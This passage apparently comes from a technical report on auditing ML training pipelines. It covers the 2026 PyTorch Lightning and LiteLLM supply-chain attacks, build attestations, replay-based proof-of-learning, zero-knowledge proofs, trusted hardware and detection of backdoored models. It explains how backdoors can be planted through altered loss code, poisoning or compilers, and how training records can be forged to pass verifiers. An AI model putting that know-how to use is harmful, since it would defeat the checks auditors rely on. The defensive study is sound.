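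On April 30, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning on PyPI, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, 13 minutes apart. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026), the second contained the same malicious code as the first, with small changes to the loader and the package's description to avoid detection.

When a program imported Lightning, a modified file in the package started a hidden background process. That process downloaded a program for running JavaScript and used it to run an 11-megabyte script. The script searched for passwords and access keys for cloud services and GitHub. It could also use stolen tokens to publish infected versions of other packages.

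Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Sonatype attributes the release to a compromised publisher account. A week after the attack, *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the cause was still unclear and that the company behind Lightning was investigating a developer's account, its build system and outside dependencies. If the attackers uploaded the files from a stolen account, users could have rejected them by requiring proof that the official pipeline had built them. But the malicious files might have come with valid proof if the attackers had taken over the build system. Paganini quotes Microsoft as saying it saw the malware on only a small number of devices.

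The reports on both incidents describe malware that steals credentials, and none describes a changed loss function, altered weights or a backdoored model. The concern for training is an inference from the attackers' access. LiteLLM's malicious files ran inside every Python process with that process's permissions, and Lightning's ran inside the program that imported the package, which in a training job is the trainer. Code in either position could have replaced the loss function in memory. Both attacks also let the attackers run any other code they chose on the machine, and the stolen keys might later have given them access to stored checkpoints.

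An auditor should therefore check whether any of these versions was installed during the run, even if the run took place long after PyPI removed them, because removal does not affect copies already on a machine or in a saved container.

### Listing and pinning what is installed

The auditor should list dependencies from the disk or container image that the run used, because the developer's own list of requirements usually names only the libraries the developer chose and omits the ones those libraries depend on. The auditor also needs the versions of Python, the operating system's libraries, the compilers, the graphics drivers and the numerical libraries that come with them. The auditor should also look for files that don't belong to any listed package, especially .pth files and sitecustomize.py.

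It is safer to audit the software environment from a separate machine with the suspect disk attached as data. Using Python to list its packages would have started the LiteLLM malware. Cornelißen notes that a plain file search can find the affected version without starting Python.

The developer should then pin each dependency by hash. A lock file records the exact version of every package and the hashes of the files that the developer approved, and pip can refuse to install anything else. The developer should likewise request container images by digest, which is a hash of the image's contents, because a name such as "latest" can point to a different image from one hour to the next. On October 21, "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious LiteLLM images.

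Pinning proves that the installed files are the ones somebody approved, but not that they were harmless when approved. A developer who updated the lock file while LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI would have recorded the malicious package's hash, and every later installation would have matched it.

Cornelißen suggests waiting a few days before using a new release. This would have avoided the October attack, which the maintainers discovered in less than two hours, and would probably have avoided the malicious Lightning versions. Waiting works because somebody else finds the problem first, so it protects much less against a change to the training calculation that might go unnoticed for months. Developers also need a way to install urgent security fixes without waiting.

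### Rebuilding from source and isolating the machines

The developer can build the most important libraries from their official source instead of downloading prebuilt packages. A build from the version tag in LiteLLM's official repository would not have included the malicious files, because the attacker never put them there.

An auditor can also check an installed package by rebuilding it and comparing the two. The comparison needs a baseline, since even clean LiteLLM releases differed from the repository in four files. An auditor who had compared earlier releases the same way would know to ignore those four and investigate the extra line in the build settings and the added files in the built package.

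Auditors can rarely rebuild everything from source, because some GPU software, including important numerical libraries, is available only as compiled binaries. For these, the auditor can check the supplier's signature and hash, but must otherwise trust the supplier or test the results.

Training machines should also have no direct internet access. They can install packages from an internal server that holds only approved files. The LiteLLM malware had to contact outside servers to send credentials and fetch new code, so it could not have sent credentials from a machine that was unable to reach those servers. LiteLLM therefore told users to assume that their credentials had been stolen if the affected machine was connected to the internet.

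However, isolation does much less against malware that carries all its instructions. An altered loss function can plant a backdoor without a network connection, and the backdoor leaves the machine inside the finished model. Other tools on the same machine also have to be isolated from the trainer. Reinforcement learning code might use a package like LiteLLM to call a grader model. Running that package in a separate container, under an account that can't write to the training files, keeps a compromised version away from the trainer, although it could still change the scores the grader returns.

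### Recording what loads during the run

An approved list describes only what should run. The developer has to record what actually runs during the job, because the evidence in memory disappears when the job ends.

For each training process, the record should include every Python file and compiled library that it loaded, along with their hashes, the startup settings, the driver version and any other programs that the process started. If $A$ is the set of approved hashes and $L$ the set of loaded ones, the files to investigate are

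$$L \setminus A$$

which means everything that loaded without approval. On a machine with the malicious LiteLLM release, this set should contain the attacker's startup files, provided that $A$ came from an independent build of the official source. If the developer had built $A$ by hashing whatever the package installed, the malicious files would be in $A$ as well and the comparison would find nothing. The package's own list of contents included all three of them.

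As with hashes and logs, something outside the process being checked should keep this record. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can record a hash of files as programs open them. The developer has to configure it to include Python files, because the interpreter reads them as ordinary data. The kernel should send the record to another machine immediately, so that an attacker who later takes over the training machine cannot rewrite it.

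A record of files also misses code that never exists as a file. The LiteLLM stealer unpacked its main program in memory from compressed text, and the background process ran code that it had downloaded. The record would still show the unapproved file that launched this code, which is enough reason to stop the run and investigate, but it would not reveal a problem if a file on the approved list did the same thing.

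### Bills of materials

Several standards let a supplier provide this kind of evidence in a form that a customer's software can check. The simplest is a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product with their versions and suppliers. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which reached version 1.7 in October 2025, and SPDX, which reached version 3.0 in 2024. Both can also describe models and datasets.

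A bill of materials is most useful after somebody has discovered a problem. A developer who kept one for every training run could find out within minutes which runs had Lightning 2.6.3 installed, but before the discovery the entry would have looked like any other version number.

The list alone proves very little, even if the supplier signs it. A signature shows who made the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is complete. A tool that reads only package names and versions would have recorded "litellm 1.107.0" and missed the added files, so an auditor should ask for file hashes and a list made from the finished container.

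### Build attestations and SLSA

An attestation is a signed statement of how a file was produced and from what inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known standard for build attestations. Version 1.2, from November 2025, has three levels for builds. Level 1 requires an attestation. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from interfering with one another and to prevent the build's own instructions from accessing the signing key.

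Besides checking the signature, a customer should confirm that the hash in the attestation matches the file, that they trust the build service, and that the source repository and build settings are the ones they expected. If all of this holds, the attestation shows that a particular service built the file in the way described, but it does not show whether the source was safe.

In the spring of 2026, LiteLLM was adding SLSA attestations so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". The malicious release in October did come from LiteLLM, in the sense that its system built it. Whether an attestation would have exposed the attack depends on what it listed. SLSA has a field for everything a build fetches, but the standard requires only a best effort at completeness. An attestation would have looked normal if it listed the official release repository and left out the lookalike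 that the release instructions pointed to. A customer might still have caught the attack by checking which version of the instructions had run, since the attacker had changed them without approval.

Version 1.2 also added four levels for source code. The highest requires two people to approve every change. A customer who accepted only source attested at that level, from the correct repository, would have had grounds to reject the October release. But the stolen tokens showed that a record of two approvals doesn't prove that two people gave them.

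### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can build a package separately and compare hashes. If their hashes match that of the published package, the official build system is very unlikely to have altered the package, because an attacker would have had to compromise every builder in the same way.

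A mismatch is weaker evidence because builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as timestamps or the order in which a tool reads files. Developers have to remove these differences before the comparison is useful. A match shows only that the package corresponds to its source. It can't reveal a backdoor hidden in the source, because every builder would reproduce it.

Thompson's attack survives a reproducible build when everyone uses the same compromised compiler. David Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling, and set it out fully in a 2009 dissertation. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its instructions will differ because another compiler produced them. The auditor then uses it to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is honest and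 was built by compiling that source with itself, the second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit.

A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, assuming the second compiler does not contain the same hidden change. This is a weaker assumption than trusting a single compiler. The test requires the suspect compiler's source, which rules out proprietary compilers.

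The table shows how these kinds of evidence would perform against three attacks on a library.

| Evidence | Upload with a stolen token, as in March | Official pipeline building other source, as in October | Compromised compiler, as in Thompson's lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Identifies affected runs after a public warning | Identifies affected runs after a public warning | The same, if it lists the compiler |
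| Pinning by hash | Blocks the new version until someone approves it | Blocks the new version until someone approves it | No protection if the approved file came from that compiler |
| Build attestation | Exposes it if the customer requires a valid one | Exposes it only if the customer checks the source or the release instructions | Does not expose it |
| Independent rebuild from official source | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it only with an unrelated compiler |

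### Signing the finished model

Developers can sign models as well as software. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, published in 2025 by an industry group that works on open-source security, covers models made up of many files. The signing tool computes a hash of each file, collects the hashes in a list and signs the list. A customer hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list, which reveals any changed, added or removed file.

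Verifying a model's signature proves that the customer has the files the signer signed. It would expose an edit to the weights made after signing, such as the small changes to neurons that Microsoft demonstrated. It would not expose a backdoor introduced during training, because a model signed with the backdoor already in it has an equally valid signature.

A training attestation would connect the model to the rest of the evidence. It describes the training run as a build, with hashes of the dataset, code, container and starting checkpoint as inputs and hashes of the model's files as the output. An auditor can then check that the attestation lists the dataset that passed the audit and the reviewed versions of the code and container.

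If the training program writes the attestation itself, a malicious library could falsify it. An attestation from a separate service that starts the job and controls which files it can read is harder to falsify, and trusted hardware can sign a measurement of the software that started. But both methods would still produce a valid attestation for an approved library that computes the wrong loss.

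## Checking the run by repeating parts of it

A training attestation is a signed list of a run's inputs and finished weights. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a version that also includes library versions, settings, hashed random seeds and a checksum of the logs. But signing the list doesn't prove that the inputs produce the weights. An auditor can test this by replay, recomputing part of the run from a saved checkpoint and comparing the result with the next checkpoint.

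### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned replay into a protocol in *Proof-of-Learning*, for settling disputes over who had trained a model and for checking training that a developer had handed to untrusted machines. The second use is close to a pipeline audit.

During training, the developer saves the weights every $k$ steps. For every step, the developer also records which examples went into the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. Publishing fixes the record before the verifier asks any questions.

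The verifier then works through these steps:

1. Check the starting weights. If the developer claims a random start, a statistical test compares each layer with the claimed distribution. If training began from someone else's checkpoint, that checkpoint needs a record of its own.
2. Choose an interval and load the saved weights $W_t$ from its beginning.
3. Fetch the recorded examples and check their hashes.
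4. Train for $k$ steps with the recorded settings, which gives new weights $W'_{t+k}$.
5. Compare these with the developer's saved weights and accept the interval if

$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ measures distance, such as the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and $\delta$ is the largest distance the verifier permits.

The weights alone are often not enough to restart training. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a 13-billion-parameter model with these averages takes up 156 gigabytes, and 1,000 such checkpoints take up 156 terabytes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) calls proof-of-learning impractical at scale because of this storage requirement. Its method instead records a small mathematical summary of the model's state at every update.

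### Whose code the replay runs

Replaying a training run with the same compromised code reproduces the compromise. If the verifier uses the developer's container and a library inside it alters the loss to insert a backdoor, the replay inserts the same backdoor and the checkpoints match, which shows only that the developer kept accurate records.

In the four-email spam filter from the code audit, the parameters were $w = 2$ and $b = -1$, and the correct gradient was 0.0918 for $w$ and 0.1709 for $b$. With a step size of 0.1, honest code moves the parameters to 1.9908 and −1.0171. The compromised code, which gives half the loss to mislabeled copies, computes gradients of 0.4668 and 0.4209, so it records 1.9533 and −1.0421.

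A verifier who replays this step with the compromised code gets exactly the recorded values. A verifier who uses clean code gets a distance of

$$\sqrt{0.0375^2 + 0.0250^2} \approx 0.045$$

which is far larger than any rounding error in such a small calculation.

The verifier therefore needs independently reviewed code and a separately built environment, with libraries built from their official source on machines that the developer's accounts can't reach. Jia and colleagues require the training algorithm to come from a list of accepted ones, so that a thief can't use a custom loss to steer a model toward stolen weights. A pipeline audit needs this rule just as much.

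Choi and colleagues suggest that a verifier without suitable hardware could ask the developer to repeat a chosen interval of training on the developer's own cluster and save checkpoints more often. This helps against a developer who lies about the data, but if the cluster's software is compromised, the repeated training will be compromised too.

Training with clean code on clean data from a clean starting checkpoint should not produce backdoored weights, so the record of a compromised run has to depart from clean training somewhere. A verifier who replays the run with clean code has to find where. Replay misses attacks that clean code will faithfully repeat, including poisoned data, a backdoored starting checkpoint, and a malicious choice of batch order or random numbers. It also doesn't cover changes made after the last checkpoint, so the verifier still needs the hash comparison described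 earlier.

### How many intervals to replay

Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoint intervals and an attacker altered $m$ of them. If the verifier replays $n$ intervals at random, and replay always exposes an altered one, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{1000-m}{n}}{\binom{1000}{n}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered interval. Replaying 60 intervals costs about 6% of the original training computation.

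| Altered intervals | Chance that 60 replays find one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 57 |
| 5 | 27% | 450 |
| 1 | 6% | 950 |

Sampling would work well against the loss attack that waited until the last third of training on ImageNet. About 333 of the 1,000 intervals would contain altered batches, and 60 random replays would almost certainly include at least one of them. The same sample would probably miss a single edit to the weights between two checkpoints, because only one interval would fail.

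A verifier can improve on these odds by always replaying the last interval and any interval in which the weights moved unusually far. It should randomly choose the other intervals to replay, and the developer must not learn the selection before handing over the record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, points out that this order favors the verifier because the developer has to commit to a record without knowing how the verifier will check it.

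### Why honest runs differ

Replay is complicated because the same code and data often give different weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In the standard 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store the last digit of 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1.

A graphics processor adds up huge numbers of products, and the order of addition can change from run to run. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) explain one cause in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Machine-learning frameworks use auto-tuning, which times several versions of an operation and picks the fastest. Another program running on the machine can change which version is fastest, and different versions add the products in different orders.

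Suliman and colleagues measured the effect by recomputing single training steps ten times on four small networks. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the largest distance was around $10^{-8}$ on the same processor and $10^{-7}$ when they switched between two processor models. Less precise number formats, which developers use to speed up training, gave larger errors. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, the error reached $6 \times 10^{-4}$ for the largest network, which had 5.7 million parameters.

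These differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues trained image classifiers for 78,000 steps and measured the error, which is the distance between the original and repeated models, as a share of the distance between two models trained independently. On CIFAR-10, the error was 0.1% after replaying one step and 95.5% after repeating the whole run, even though both runs started from the same weights, used the same batches and involved no tampering. A verifier therefore has to replay short intervals, restarting each time from a recorded checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data, as many developers already do, kept the error well below that of a full repeat.

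### What deterministic training costs

Frameworks can force operations to run in a fixed order. When Jia and colleagues tried this in PyTorch, the reproduction error after a full run on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.5% to 56.9%, but training required much more computation and accuracy dropped by more than one percentage point. The error did not improve for a larger network on a harder dataset. Suliman and colleagues later turned off auto-tuning in TensorFlow 2.15 and got zero error for the digit-reading network when they used the same processor. Training lost the speed that auto-tuning provides, and the error between different processors was still about $10^{-6}$.

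If the error should be zero, the permitted distance can be zero too, which leaves no margin for an attacker to exploit. Some researchers treat any difference as a sign of foul play, according to Suliman and colleagues, who consider that unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware. A verifier who calibrates on their own processor and permits a distance of only $10^{-8}$ could reject an honest developer who used a different processor.

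Exact agreement also lets an auditor locate a fault efficiently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor repeats the whole run and compares a single hash of all the checkpoints with the trainer's. If the hashes differ, the auditor and the trainer find the first step at which they disagree, and a judge recomputes only that step. Even harmless rounding differences change the hash, so the method has to prevent them during training. The auditor also needs enough compute to repeat the full run.

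The more closely the verifier copies the original software and hardware, the smaller the permitted distance can be, but the more suspect components the two runs share. The verifier can address this by replaying some intervals twice. The first replay uses the same library versions, rebuilt from source, on the same model of processor, with a permitted distance at or near zero. It could expose a small change in the developer's copy of a library. The second uses a different framework or processor and permits a larger distance. It could expose a large change in a component that the original run and the first replay share, such as a proprietary numerical library.

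### What an attacker can hide in the permitted distance

In the spam-filter example, the distance shrinks in proportion to the backdoor's share of the loss. At a share of 1%, the distance is 0.0009, so the backdoor would pass a check that permits a distance of 0.001. The verifier restarts each interval from the developer's checkpoint, so each check measures only the deviation from that interval, even though these small deviations can accumulate in the model.

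In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues exploited the permitted distance to forge complete training records for models they had not trained. They set the permitted distance at 0.008, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Deviations of 0.008 in the same direction over 125 intervals would add up to 1.

Their first attack starts with made-up initial weights and a stolen final model. The forger saves evenly spaced points on the straight line between them as "checkpoints" and claims to have trained with a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier replays an interval, the weights barely move. The recorded weights also move very little, so the two results fall within the permitted distance. For example, if the recorded weights move by 0.004 and the replayed weights by 0.00001, the results are about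 0.004 apart, which is within the permitted 0.008. The attack passed even when the verifier replayed every interval, and it took about one arithmetic operation per weight for each checkpoint.

Fang and colleagues stopped it by comparing the error with the size of the updates. If $g$ is the recorded change in the weights and $g'$ the replayed one, the verifier accepts only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert)$$

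With $\alpha = 1$, the forged interval fails because 0.004 is greater than 0.00001. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, though Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop all future ones.

The rule is good at catching fabricated checkpoints but too loose to catch a backdoor added to real training. In the spam-filter example, it would accept a backdoor that made up 20% of the loss, because the error (0.018) would still be smaller than the honest update (0.019). An auditor therefore needs a second limit, based on the errors that repeated honest runs produce.

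The second attack exploited the way the verifier chose which intervals to replay. To save computation, Jia and colleagues had suggested replaying only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because they expected that a forger would have to make large updates. Fang and colleagues put five large but genuine updates into each pass and faked the rest, so a verifier who checked the five largest always picked the genuine ones. If the verifier chooses intervals at random, the forger can't control which ones are checked.

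An insider can also leave the checkpoints alone and forge the batch records, by training on poisoned examples and then replacing them in the log with clean ones that have nearly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues tested existing methods for making such swaps. Replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the rounding error in an honest run in the 32-bit format, and at least 100 times larger in bfloat16, so a well-calibrated verifier would notice. When they replaced only one example in a batch of 100 and used bfloat16, the error varied a lot during training and was sometimes about as large as the rounding error in an honest run.

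Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) include both proof-of-learning and the verification of training data in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues address a harder problem than proof-of-learning, which has to resist only forgers who want to use less compute than honest training would take. Their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Data, is meant to show which data produced a model even if the developer is willing to use a great deal of compute to support a false claim. It combines replay with a seed commitment and a low-compute test of whether the model learned from particular examples.

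The seed commitment derives the random seed from the dataset:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_n) \circ r\big)$$

$H$ is a cryptographic hash, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training examples, and $\circ$ joins the hashes end to end. The developer picks $r$, a 32-bit number, to allow more than one experiment on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. A verifier with the hashes can recompute the seed and check both.

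Changing one character in one example gives an unrelated order and unrelated starting weights. Because neither is known until the data is final, a developer can't choose convenient starting weights or design examples to push the model in a particular direction at a particular moment. This also leaves little room for the batch-order attacks described earlier. A malicious developer could still try several values of $r$ and keep the most favorable result, but could not arrange the batches freely.

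The cheap test relies on temporary overfitting. Shortly after a language model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage a little better than similar text it has not seen, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.20 at two consecutive checkpoints, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.20 to 3.05. The score rises from 0 to 0.15, which suggests that the model was trained on that passage at some point between the two checkpoints. Losses vary, so a single passage is weak evidence, but an average over many passages is informative.

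In the main experiments, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the score for each stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. Published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern, which was clearer in larger models. Testing 1% of the examples was enough, so the new checks would take about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training.

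The researchers then forged records in several ways:

- They joined the first half of one run to the second half of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no lingering memory of the data before it.
- They invented checkpoints along a line between two real ones. The validation loss looked normal, but the invented checkpoints had no memory of the data they had supposedly just learned from.
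- They skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in an interval. The test distinguished all three from honest training.
- They secretly added data to one interval, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more from a collection of computer code. The memory test missed this, because the verifier can't test examples that nobody disclosed. The weights moved further than usual, however, and replaying the interval confirmed the difference.

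The last case is the most relevant to a compromised pipeline, and the amounts were large. An interval contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% is nearly 25 million. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 420,000 tokens of poison, less than 0.1% of such an interval, were enough to make models produce gibberish. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't catch small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It can also miss small edits to the weights. An attacker might hide a larger addition by skipping an equal amount of real data, which keeps the weights from moving suspiciously far, but the test for skipped data might then detect the omission.

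The version of the loss attack that adds poisoned copies would probably also pass the memory test, because the model learns from every audited example. The reduced version, which replaced 5% of the film reviews, might look like skipped data, but nobody has tested either case.

The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the seed has to come from data that exists before training. If the developer saved every attempt and score, a verifier can still replay the updates that followed from them. This replay doesn't check the grader or environment, which need the separate checks described earlier.

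### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier who replays a sample can't be certain about the other intervals, and has to see the data and weights. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems by letting a developer prove that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. The developer first commits to the data and weights, which fixes them as publishing a hash would. They then write each update as a large set of equations and prove that the committed numbers satisfy them.

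A valid proof of a whole run shows, except with negligible probability, that every update followed from the committed data under the stated program. If a compromised library, compiler or driver computed something else, the developer could not produce a valid proof. The chance of detecting a single altered interval would rise from 6% to near certainty.

But the proof takes the stated program as given. If someone derives the equations from the altered loss code, the proof will correctly establish that the developer ran the altered loss. A reviewer therefore has to do a form of code audit, checking that the equations describe the intended loss, update rule and source of random numbers.

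The main obstacle is the computation needed to generate proofs. Among the existing systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest model for which a system proves the updates themselves has 10.1 million parameters. That system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove each update, although checking the resulting proof takes only 130 milliseconds. At that speed, proving a run of 78,000 updates, like the ones in *Proof-of-Learning*, would take more than two years. Kaizen keeps the final proof small by having each step's proof also confirm the previous one, as the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains.

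*zkDL* (2023) is much faster on a model of similar size. It reports less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 78,000 updates would take less than a day. The two figures are not directly comparable because the networks and proof methods differ. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

Researchers have made proofs for language models more manageable by proving only a limited kind of fine-tuning, LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *VeriLoRA* (2025) sets out a proof for each training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but that figure warrants caution because long passages of the paper are about unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing. Neither approach verifies how the frozen weights were produced, so a backdoor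 in the starting checkpoint would remain.

Reported times for larger models can be misleading. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but their system is designed to prove how well a finished model scores, not how it was trained. The auditor picks the test examples after the developer has committed to the weights. The timing covers the main operations on synthetic inputs. A backdoored model that scores well on the auditor's examples would receive a valid certificate.

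### Attestation by trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can provide evidence about a run with less computation than repeating parts of it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware signs a measurement, in effect a hash, of the software loaded into it. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's version extends this protection to graphics processors and encrypts the traffic between them.

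The signed measurement shows an auditor what software the original run started with, which replay does not. It also rules out many kinds of interference by a cloud provider or by other programs on the machine. But if a developer had built a training container that included the malicious LiteLLM release, the hardware would still have signed the measurement and protected the attacker's code from outside interference.

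The measurement is useful only if the auditor can compare it with one computed from an independently built and reviewed container. It also describes the software at launch, so it wouldn't cover code that a program downloaded later. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar condition when it defines a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a correctly constructed program does what it is told. Neither the signature nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that the program was correctly constructed or benign.

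Trusted hardware doesn't have to prove each update, so its overhead comes mainly from encryption and isolation. That overhead depends on how much data the processors exchange, so a figure for one processor running a trained model doesn't apply to training on thousands of them. Older graphics processors lack these protections, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that running full-scale training inside a protected central processor is often impractical. Its design keeps the random numbers, the optimizer and the model's state in the protected area, sends the heavy gradient calculations to an ordinary graphics processor, and recomputes a random part of the results. This is replay during the run, with trusted hardware as the verifier. As with other replay, the verifier's code, here in the protected area, must be clean.

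| Method | What a pass establishes | Largest model in the tests above | Added cost | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of random intervals | The sampled intervals follow from the recorded data under the verifier's code, within the permitted distance | 124 million parameters for replay, 1 billion for the memory test | About 6% of training computation for 60 of 1,000 intervals, plus storage | The other intervals, and anything the verifier's code shares with the original |
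| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every update follows the stated program | About 10 million parameters when all weights are trained | From under 1 second to 882 seconds per update | Whether the stated program, data and starting weights are benign |
| Trusted hardware | Genuine hardware started the measured software and shielded it from the rest of the machine | No limit from the method itself, but it needs processors with the feature | Encryption and isolation, which vary with the traffic between processors | Whether the measured software is benign, and code that arrives after launch |

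## Testing the finished model

Replay, proofs and trusted hardware all examine how someone produced a model. An auditor can also test the model itself, which, unlike every other check, doesn't require knowing which part of the pipeline to suspect. If a compromise during training changed the model's behavior, the change has to be in the weights, whether it came from the data, the loss code, a library, the random numbers or the starting checkpoint.

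A backdoor is hard to find in a large model because the model has billions of weights, none labeled with its purpose, and the auditor usually doesn't know what triggers the backdoor or what it does.

### Testing the program that people run

The auditor should first scan the model's files for ordinary malware. Microsoft warns that an attacker can put malicious code into a model file, so that loading the model runs the code. Standard malware scanners look for this kind of code, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights.

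The deployed program needs testing as well as the weights. Clifford and colleagues showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor that the weights don't contain. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that works with an ordinary compiler, using a model that behaves like a clean one until it is compiled. Compilation slightly changes how the model's arithmetic rounds, and the attacker prepares the model so that these differences activate a backdoor. In tests on six models and three compilers, the trigger worked 100% of the time after compilation, and behavior on clean inputs did not change.

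An auditor who scans only the original weights doesn't test the compiled program that people actually use. But that program often doesn't expose the internal values that many scanners need, so the auditor may have to rely on its outputs.

### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

The simplest method is to run the model on many inputs and look for bad behavior. This requires no access to the weights, and auditors can use statistics to estimate how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

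Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 ordinary junk emails through the spam filter, and it blocks all of them. As with spot checks of a dataset, after $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the share of such emails that the filter lets through is about $3/n$. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the filter lets through less than 0.03% of junk mail like the mail in the test. This doesn't cover junk mail containing "blue heron ledger", because none of the test emails included the phrase. The attacker can put it in every email they send, and nearly all of those emails will get through.

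Running more tests doesn't help much. If one ordinary email in a billion contains the trigger phrase, the auditor needs to test about 3 billion emails for a 95% chance of including one that does. Guessing the phrase isn't practical either. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word phrases, which would take about 250 years to test at 1,000 a second. The auditor also doesn't know that the trigger has three words.

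An auditor can sometimes set off a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses from backdoored language models. Backdoors can also have side effects. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, found that some poisoned models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness, and that poisoned models became easier to manipulate into breaking their safety rules. Such symptoms are worth investigating, but an auditor can't count on them. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues built scored the same on capability tests as an unpoisoned model.

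### Searching for a trigger and classifying weights

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up. For an image model, a scanner pastes a random patch onto a set of clean pictures and measures how strongly the model then favors a particular category. It uses the gradient to improve the patch, much as training does to improve the weights, and repeats the search for each category. If a small patch moves nearly every picture into one category, the model may have a backdoor. The method usually requires the weights and assumes that the trigger is small and always looks about the same.

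A weight classifier predicts whether a model is backdoored from its weights, without running it. The auditor collects many models known to be clean or backdoored and computes statistics from their weights, such as the average and largest value in each layer, then trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics to separate the two groups. This is fast, but it requires a collection of models similar to the suspect one, and it assumes that any backdoor in the suspect model changes the weights in the same way as the backdoors in the collection.

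### The TrojAI tests

The US intelligence program TrojAI tested both methods on a large scale. Reese and colleagues explain that the program was meant for organizations that receive a finished model and can't inspect the pipeline. Its test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from recognizing traffic signs to detecting malware. The largest had 9 billion parameters.

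In each round, research teams received models to practice on, then submitted their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran them offline on hidden models. Most rounds also had a separate holdout set, which could reveal whether a team had tuned its detector to the test models.

The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Purdue University's trigger-inversion detectors scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds on images and text. Other results were weaker, including the 0.71 that a detector from the research institute SRI scored in a round on network traffic.

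The first round on large language models had only 12 test models, and four teams scored a perfect 1.00. If half of the models had backdoors, random scores would separate the two groups perfectly once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But teams could submit repeatedly, there was no holdout set, and the triggers were unusually easy to find. When researchers gave one model the word "mercury", it completed the trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

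The same detectors did much worse on backdoors that worked less reliably. Backdoors in the original test had to succeed more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to random guessing. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable backdoor. In an earlier round on question answering, though, less reliable backdoors reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

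Reese and colleagues describe several other problems:

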